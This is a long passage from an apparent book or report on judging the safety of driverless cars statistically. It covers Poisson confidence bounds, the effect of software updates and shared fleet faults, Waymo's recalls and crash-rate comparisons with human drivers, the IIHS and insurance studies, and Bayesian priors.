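Growth models assume that every change makes the program better, but an update can also introduce a fault, as happened with Waymo's cars in 2025. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new release, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and dates the first known case to September 22. By November 14 its cars had received 12 citations for this behavior, though they hadn't hit anyone. Miles driven on earlier software, however many, could not have revealed the fault.

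The Poisson formula shows exactly how much an old record is worth after an update. Suppose the first version of the software has failure rate r₁ and drives n₁ miles, the second has rate r₂ and drives n₂ miles, and so on. Then

chance of no failure = exp(−(r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + …))

If no failure occurs, the sum in brackets must be below 3.0 at 95% confidence. Dividing by the total mileage gives the usual limit of 3/n, but here it applies to the average failure rate of all the versions, weighted by the miles each has driven, and not to the rate of the newest version.

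Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a serious crash, including 10 million on its current software. The average crash rate over all versions is then below 3 per 100 million miles. But if earlier versions were nearly perfect, the current one could have a rate as high as 30 per 100 million. Its own 10 million miles give the same bound, so the earlier miles do not lower it. The limit of 3 per 100 million applies to the current version only if the developer can show that this version is no worse than the average of its predecessors.

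Restarting the count with each software change severely limits the evidence a developer can accumulate. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks would drive 24 million miles on each version. Even if no one died over that distance, the upper bound on the fatality rate would be 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 11 times the American rate. To lower the bound to the American rate, the developer would have to leave the software unchanged for more than 15 months, without fixing any faults found during that time.

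Developers therefore need evidence that the new version is no worse. The small size of a change is poor evidence. Ladkin retells a story about Linux, whose core program leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because it uses the leftover contents to generate random numbers. Someone added code to tidy up by clearing that memory, and the random-number generator stopped working properly. Relying on the past record of a system's unchanged parts is also risky. In Waymo's school-bus fault, an old feature made the cars drive on, but it had caused no such trouble until engineers changed the predictions it relied on. The past record is better evidence for parts that the software barely affects, such as door latches.

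A developer can also replay old recordings through the new version, which tests for known failures but not new ones, or release the update to a few cars first, which catches common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. In the imaginary fleet, a trial on one car in twenty would cover 200,000 miles a week. A new fault that causes one failure per million miles would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once within 15 weeks.

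A repair counts as an update too. Waymo installed its school-bus fix between November 5 and 17, 2025. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars passed a bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes how the car stopped and sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The fix had dealt with one cause of illegal passing, but passing puts children at risk whatever the cause. In November 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving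 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

### Records from other conditions

Companies often tell industrial safety engineers that software is "proven in use", offering an existing program's years of trouble-free service in place of new tests for a new safety task. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a common case. A client wants to run a safety function on an existing operating system with fewer than one failure per 10 million hours, and has logs of about 100 million hours in which the function never failed. By the rule of three, 30 million hours would have been enough.

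Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim. An operating system's response depends on everything that has happened since it started, so the proper unit of testing is a whole run, from start-up to shutdown. Two runs are rarely the same. They conclude that the bound would hold only if the new use repeated exactly the runs in the logs, which they consider implausible.

That is stricter than the statistics require. A pollster who questions a random sample of voters learns about the electorate even if those voters are never questioned again. Past runs can likewise put an upper bound on the failure rate of future runs, as long as both come from the same distribution. The client's claim is still weak, because the logs come from other users doing other things, and there is no evidence that the new use will produce the same kinds of runs in the same proportions. The bound is much easier to justify for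 some nuclear plant protection systems, which return to the same starting state after each demand.

A condition can also go unnoticed because it never varies. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer had deliberately tried to avoid making a program depend on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it didn't depend on them at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. No amount of past service would have revealed the dependence if the signal had always been there.

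For driving, the effect of a new mix of conditions can be calculated. Suppose a car has driven 50 million miles on dry roads and 1 million in rain, all without a serious failure. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 6 per 100 million miles. Given this record, all of the remaining risk could come from driving in rain, at a rate of up to 3 failures per million miles. If the car moves to a city where 20% of driving is in rain, the overall bound rises to 60 failures per 100 million miles. Both the bound and rain's share of the driving have grown about tenfold. In general, the bound rises by the same factor as the condition's share that grows most. The test gives no bound for a condition that never occurred in it.

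Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) notes. Its earlier miles on surface streets provided little evidence about how its cars would handle a closed freeway ramp. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognize signs closing a ramp and drove past the signs into construction zones.

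Narrowing the operating conditions weakens the evidence from past driving far less. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected what might have been impassable floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of such floods, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). If the excluded driving made up 1% of all miles, every other condition's share of the miles would rise by a factor of about 1.01, and so would the bound.

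### Many rare hazards

The flood recall covered driving systems dating back to March 2022, but the recall report lists only one event. A car may have many such weaknesses, each so unusual that it appears once in years of driving or not at all. In a heavy-tailed distribution, many different rare situations together make up a large share of the risk. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that such a distribution could defeat the usual method of driving cars to find problems and then fixing them.

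Two hypothetical cars each have a serious failure once every 100,000 miles. Car A has 10 hazards that it can't handle, and each comes up once per million miles. Car B has 10,000 such hazards, and each comes up once per billion miles. Both cars drive 10 million miles, and after each failure engineers fix the car so that the same hazard never causes another.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at the start | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
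| Chance that a given hazard appears in 10 million miles | 99.995% | 1% |
| Hazards found and fixed | all 10, almost certainly | about 100 |
| Failure rate at the end | almost zero | 1 per 101,000 miles |

Car B's engineers have done ten times as much repair work as Car A's but have removed only 1% of the risk. Halving the risk would take 693 million miles and 5,000 repairs. Engineers can tell which car they have by watching the failures, because Car A's soon stop, while Car B's continue at almost the same pace and are different every time.

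This argument depends on how many hazards each repair fixes. If the 10,000 hazards came in families of 50, and fixing one hazard fixed its whole family, the same 10 million miles would remove 39% of Car B's risk instead of 1%. Engineers hope for this effect when they retrain a model on a failure, since the model may also learn something about similar situations. However, the example assumes that repairs never introduce new hazards, which is too optimistic.

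After a second group of incidents in May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway driving and changed its software to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow down in them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that freeway service began to resume on June 25. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Without the freeway mileage for each period, we can't tell whether the repair lowered the incident rate, but it clearly didn't cover every kind of closure.

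The other recall Rivers describes concerns an even more specific situation. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision. Few test plans would include that sequence, and a fleet could easily drive for years without encountering it.

### Separately written programs

An engineer who can't show that one program is reliable enough might use three, written by separate teams from the same specification. The system follows the majority, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one input a second, the system would fail about once per 100 million hours, even though testers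 could check each program in a reasonable time.

The calculation holds only if the three programs fail independently. Without that assumption, the system failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one per 100 hours.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss. They had 27 versions of a program written, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000. Failures on the same input were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers found the same.

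Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version independently fails on 70% of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on 7 inputs in 10,000, the rate Knight and Leveson observed. Any two versions fail together on 49% of the hard inputs, or about 5 inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together on only about 5 in 10 million, a thousand times fewer. The same could happen to a car with two separate vision systems if both have trouble with low sun.

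Testing also can't confirm that versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once per 100,000 hours, so independence would imply about 3 joint failures per 10 billion hours, but the true rate is one per 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. The engineers might well conclude that the versions are independent, when the system is actually more than 300 times less reliable than they believe. Redundancy may still make a system safer, but the size of the improvement can't be calculated from the reliability of the separate parts.

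### One fault in every car

The cars in a driverless fleet all run the same program, so any fault in it is in every car.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, all with the same collision-detection software. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, a test of 5 million miles would have had a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the fault.

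Waymo's recalls have followed the size of its fleet. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), from May of that year, covers 1,212 vehicles and puts the share with the defect at 100%. The later ones are larger:

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before a school bus has retracted its stop arm | 12 citations, no collisions |
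| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | 1 event |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 entries |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents, no collisions |

A shared fault also makes failures occur in groups. The 13 entries in the July report happened on three days, with one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. If the software misreads the way a road crew has closed a lane, every Waymo car that comes along may make the same mistake. Three more Waymo cars entered the same closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, according to the Associated Press.

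The usual error bars are too narrow for such a record because they treat the 13 failures as independent. On that assumption, the Poisson model gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 22 expected failures over the same exposure. But the failures are better described as three occasions with an average of 4.3 cars each. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8 expected occasions, or about 3 to 38 failures. Even that interval is too narrow, because the number of cars per occasion also varies.

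Shared failures also weaken the evidence from a failure-free record. If a fleet drives 300 million miles without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of one failure per 100 million miles. When several cars can fail together, that limit applies to occasions of failure. If each occasion would involve 4.3 cars on average, the fleet could still have 4.3 car failures per 100 million miles. It also matters when and where the miles were driven. Adding up the miles of many cars works for independent failures, but a thousand cars driven in one city on one day all encounter the same weather and only one season.

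For faults that arrive with an update, the relevant exposure is the number of releases rather than miles. Suppose one release in 50 contains a fault that causes 20 serious crashes before the developer withdraws it. In the long run, such faults add 0.4 serious crashes per release. A developer still has an even chance of getting through 34 releases without such a fault, and by then the fleet may have driven hundreds of millions of miles with an excellent safety record. Yet 34 clean releases are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a serious fault in one release in twelve. Human drivers don't all start making the same new mistake at once, which is partly why national crash rates change so slowly.

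When cars share a program, a good repair also reaches every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet for the school-bus fault in 12 days and restricted driving near floods within hours. Showing that a repair has worked is harder. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state still considered them a hazard despite the earlier corrections. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. The most direct evidence would be many driverless freeway miles without another incursion, but the ban also covers testing, so Waymo can't collect those miles in California.

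## What the driverless mileage shows so far

Waymo's history supports the third premise of the argument against relying on tests, that exposure before release is limited. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, but by the end of 2022 its cars had driven less than a million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers would have had about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would have provided almost no evidence of safety.

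But exposure keeps growing after release, and Waymo's has grown about 300-fold since then. The early mileages below come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The 2025 figure comes from *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article on crash reports in the newsletter Understanding AI, and the latest comes from Waymo itself. The last column uses Waymo's current human benchmark for crashes that seriously injure or kill someone.

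| By the end of | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 million | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 10 million | 2 |
| 2024 | 50 million | 11 |
| 2025 | 170 million | 36 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 58 |

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA. Waymo takes its crash counts from those reports and publishes a list of them so outsiders can check. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and state mileage estimates from the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and heavy vehicles. For both Waymo and human drivers, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of fault.

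Waymo also weights the human benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. When it introduced this adjustment in 2024, the benchmark rose by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, according to Waymo's release notes. The adjustment makes sense, but it makes Waymo's cars look better in comparison with human drivers. It can't correct for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

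NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury benchmark by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so if any of those go unreported, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data include only vehicles that something hit. This rule leaves out crashes that a car contributes to without being touched, which may matter more for driverless cars. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car onto U.S. Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it wasn't approved for freeways, and it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The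 comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. It also excludes such crashes for human drivers, but they may be less likely to stop in a freeway lane on reaching the edge of their permitted area.

### The results through June 2026

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes for human drivers, which leaves 3 for Waymo. The other counts below are calculated the same way, and the 95% intervals come from the exact Poisson method.

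| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Airbag in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 286 | 95% (92% to 98%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

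These intervals account only for chance. They also assume that crashes occur independently. That is more plausible here than for faults such as entering closed freeway lanes, because other drivers start most of the crashes. Understanding AI examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, a vehicle or bicycle hit it from another direction, and two involved no contact with the Waymo. The other four had mixed or unclear causes. One of these happened near a school in Santa Monica, where a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting a child.

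The size of the reduction varied by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it can do little to prevent another driver from hitting it while it is stopped. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the counts were 9 and 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

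The count of three serious crashes is less certain than the others. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report rates someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal. It has to request these reports, and it marks a crash as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. In June 2026, an SUV traveling at high speed hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's percentages imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, which is probably a fatal one from September 2025. The Scottsdale crash therefore seems to be missing from the total, either because the police report was late or because it gave a lower rating. A few missing crashes wouldn't change the conclusion, since even ten serious crashes would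 be 83% fewer than 58.

### Why millions of miles were enough

RAND estimated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles (about 13 billion by the exact test). Waymo's result is for a different outcome and a reduction of a different size.

Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, about 20 times the death rate in RAND's benchmark (1.09 per 100 million miles). At that crash rate, the exact test for a 20% improvement needs about 660 million miles. Because the reduction is 95% rather than 20%, the requirement falls by a further factor of nearly 50, to about 14 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have three serious crashes over that distance, so having none would be significant at the 5% level. A car with a 95% lower rate would have an 86% chance of having none. Waymo's fleet reached 14 million miles in the first half of 2024.

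For injuries of any kind, the difference appeared even sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) at Waymo studied the first 7.14 million driverless miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That rate implies three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 27 at today's benchmark. Three crashes were enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate, but too few to measure it precisely. The 95% interval ran from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles, and the current estimate of 0.67 falls in the middle of it.

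Almost all the uncertainty in comparing driverless and human crash rates comes from the smaller record. This answers the objection, sometimes raised, that a few hundred million driverless miles are too few to compare with the trillions that Americans drive each year. Waymo illustrates the point with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. For that count, once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, making it larger hardly changes the confidence interval.

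### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities (from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles) than the human benchmark does (from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco). San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so an error in its benchmark would greatly change the expected total. If the true human rate there were half the benchmark, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 76%.

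Other corrections matter about as much. Without the allowance for unreported human crashes, the reduction would be 74%. Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside who could be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of their miles in California are driven without a passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars in their sample were empty. Of the empty cars' crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others did, Waymo would have about 39% more injury crashes, and the reduction would be about 75%. Removing the reporting allowance as well would lower it to about 64%.

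Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries, which is good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference. Having fewer people in harm's way is arguably a real benefit too, but the airbag figures are a better measure of how well the car drives.

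### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues approached the reporting problem differently. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that weren't on public roads, weren't crashes or didn't involve the automated system left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the driverless cars look worse. In total, 159 crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

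In 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

This method's weakness is that it relies on the researchers' judgment. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues take this to suggest that their count was, if anything, too high. But 16% of the rest is about 90 crashes, and counting every crash with police involvement would give about 180 instead of 159. If Waymo's share rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 64% lower than human drivers'.

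The cities differ far more in this study than in the total. The two comparisons below use different outcomes, so only the general pattern can be compared.

| City | IIHS: driverless miles | IIHS: Waymo crashes | IIHS: difference from human drivers | Waymo: injury crashes through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
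| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3% higher | 84% lower |

The Austin result doesn't show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. That is compatible with a Waymo crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there.

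In San Francisco, the human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study but 6.71 in Waymo's. The reporting allowance explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. Waymo's benchmark is the better match, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the result against the IIHS rate. Adjusting that rate only for the reporting allowance gives 1.87. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 64% lower than this unfavorable benchmark, though the size of its advantage in San Francisco remains uncertain.

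The study also shows no sign that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often because they brake unexpectedly, a common worry about cautious driverless cars. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, although that difference just misses statistical significance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

This study uses Waymo's data but not its calculations. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo's researchers on a published guide to such comparisons.

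### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting, because people who want to be paid have a reason to file them. Claims also reflect responsibility more closely than crash counts do, since a driver who hits a stopped car can claim little from its owner.

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo's researchers to compare claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found that property-damage claims were 76% less frequent for Waymo, with no injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and included some injury claims. It found that property-damage claims were 88% less frequent and injury claims 92% less frequent, the reductions described in the section on RAND's forecasts.

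The three methods have different weaknesses. Waymo's own count depends on the choice of benchmark, the IIHS count depends on the researchers' judgment, and the insurance claims comparison depends on how people behave after a crash. All three put Waymo's rate far below that of human drivers. They all rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplies, but this is a minor problem for the injury results. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction in serious crashes would still be about 94%.

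### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance the rule of three requires to show a death rate no higher than the American one. But the rule applies only if nobody dies, and people have died in at least two crashes involving driverless Waymos.

The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reports that a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car and a dog died. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. According to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the next lane. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, and that the Waymo was empty.

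There could be a third fatal crash, but probably not more. Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal data through 2024, and Waymo counts only three crashes with a serious injury or death, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. More would be possible only if police reports were missing or the Waymo had no contact with another vehicle.

The IIHS study provides a human benchmark that counts vehicles the same way. On non-freeway streets in the four urban areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. This rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, is about twice the national death rate, partly because each vehicle in a crash counts separately. Human drivers would have been involved in 6.0 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

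Two crashes instead of six is a 67% reduction, but the exact test asks how often human drivers would do that well by luck:

exp(−5.98) × (1 + 5.98 + 5.98²/2) = 6.3%

Waymo's record narrowly misses the 5% standard. The upper confidence bound on its rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human benchmark of 2.2. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. If there was a third fatal crash, the chance that a fleet with the human rate would do as well by luck rises to 15%.

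Waymo would have met the standard at 286 million miles if it had no further fatal crashes. At about 17 million miles a month, its fleet would have driven that far by the end of July 2026. Reaching that mileage would prove little, though, because nobody had set it in advance as the end of a test. If someone had, and had allowed up to two fatal crashes, a vehicle 80% safer than human drivers would probably have passed. A vehicle only 50% safer would have needed about 890 million miles for a good chance of passing the equivalent test.

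The benchmark is a bigger problem than the missing miles. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Deaths are less likely on slow streets, so the right benchmark may be lower than 2.2. If it were 20% lower, human drivers would have a 14% chance of matching Waymo's record by luck. If it were 20% higher, the chance would be 2.6%, and the result would be statistically significant. The conclusion about deaths therefore depends on an adjustment that nobody can make accurately from these data.

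A fair comparison that leaves out both crashes because the Waymo didn't cause either must also leave out human drivers who weren't to blame. If half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were mainly responsible, which is only a guess, the expected number would fall from six to three. Having none when three are expected is right at the 5% limit, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

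### Roads, weather and software versions

Waymo's comparison applies to surface streets in five warm or mild areas with very little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo does drive on freeways, but it had too few miles there for a comparison. The incidents in closed freeway lanes show that good results on city streets don't automatically carry over to freeways.

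The record also pools many software versions, so it bounds only their average failure rate. Waymo defends the pooling by pointing out that smaller groups of miles have less statistical power, and that researchers routinely pool different carmakers' versions of automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far.

The fleet now drives enough miles to check its serious-crash rate over a single quarter. Quartz reports a 94% reduction over more than 220 million miles through March 2026, which also implies three crashes. The count therefore didn't rise during the roughly 50 million miles from April to June, when human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate in that quarter was at least 72% below the human rate, or at least about 56% below if the Scottsdale crash belongs in the count. This is much better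 evidence about recent software than the pooled total, although a quarter may include more than one release. A quarter is far too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would be involved in only about one fatal crash over that distance.

### Other operators

Calculating a crash rate requires crash counts and mileage, and no other large operator publishes both. In the United States, companies must report crashes to NHTSA but do not have to report mileage.

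Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. That count includes crashes with a safety driver on board. At Waymo's overall human benchmark, human drivers would have five injury crashes in 1.3 million miles. If Zoox drove half that distance, its cars had injury crashes at twice the human rate. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower than the human rate, Zoox would have needed about 2.8 million miles with only five crashes. Without the mileage, the crash count doesn't show whether Zoox's cars did better or worse than human drivers.

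Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. By the rule of three, that period without injury crashes would be statistically significant if its cars had driven about 800,000 miles, but Tesla doesn't say how far they went. It also removes almost all the details from its crash reports, including the description of what happened, so researchers can't apply the method IIHS used. May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, reported two injury crashes. In one, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering.

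Cruise's crash count is hard to interpret without its mileage. In 2023, the year California suspended its permits, its driverless cars had 38 crashes that IIHS judged possibly reportable, most of them in San Francisco. Waymo had 16 such crashes in 9.1 million miles. For its crash rate to match that of human drivers in the San Francisco area, Cruise would have had to drive about 14 million miles that year. Anyone who knew its mileage could have made that comparison while the cars were still operating.

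The Chinese fleets lack public crash data rather than mileage. Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. That would be enough for a useful comparison of serious injuries, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts about the cars' crashes. A failure in Wuhan around the beginning of April was too large to hide. Apollo Go's cars stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

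Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require mileage reports by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. They also want one record per crash and the injury scale police use. Since June 2025, NHTSA has set minimum damage thresholds for reporting crashes without injuries, which Teoh and colleagues welcome because they had to discard many trivial incidents. But the new rules still require reports of some smaller crashes, such as those in which the automated car struck something. No data on human drivers' crashes are collected under the same rule, so Waymo announced in September 2025 that it would drop its broadest comparison, which covered every crash with any damage or injury. The change doesn't affect its comparison of police-reported crashes.

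## Needing fewer miles: prior evidence and near misses

The second premise of the argument against relying on tests is that a test record bounds a failure rate only in proportion to the miles driven. This holds if the assessor knows only the number of miles and failures, but an assessor usually knows more. The car's design may give good reason for confidence before it has driven at all, and the test drives include close calls as well as crashes. Either kind of information could reduce the driving required.

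### Updating a belief about the rate

In Bayesian inference, the assessor states beliefs about the unknown failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and revises it as test results come in. The revised distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that this car's failure rate is below a given limit.

The usual prior for a Poisson failure rate r is the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its density is proportional to r^(a−1) exp(−br). The chance of k failures in n miles is proportional to r^k exp(−rn), and Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

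posterior density ∝ r^(a+k−1) exp(−(b+n)r)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. Its average is (a + k)/(b + n), so the prior acts much like an earlier test with a failures in b miles.

An assessor who expects a new car to have about half the human death rate might choose a = 1 and b = 200 million miles. With a = 1 and no deaths in n test miles, the probability that the rate exceeds a limit p is exp(−(b + n)p). For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this probability is 11% before the test and 5% after 75 million miles without a death. The classical test needs 275 million miles, so the prior replaces 200 million miles of driving.

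Other assessors would get very different answers from the same clean record:

| Prior | a | b | Clean miles for a 95% probability of beating the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (average 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles) | 1 | 200 million | 75 million |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 176 million |
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 275 million |
| Skeptical (average 3 deaths per 100 million miles) | 3 | 100 million | 478 million |

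The flat and Jeffreys priors are both standard ways of expressing no particular opinion, yet the mileages they imply differ by about 100 million miles. The choice of prior largely determines the result when the record contains no deaths, but would matter much less if it contained a hundred.

A prior is easier to defend when it comes from data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* estimates Waymo's crash rate in each of four cities by combining the city's own record with an estimate based on the other cities. The weight on a city's own record ranges from 0.12 in Austin, with about 7 million miles, to 0.46 in Phoenix, with about 47 million. These weights fit the formula n/(b + n), where n is the city's miles and b is about 54 million miles. This method can't supply a prior for a new car that has no record in other cities.

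### The worst prior that fits

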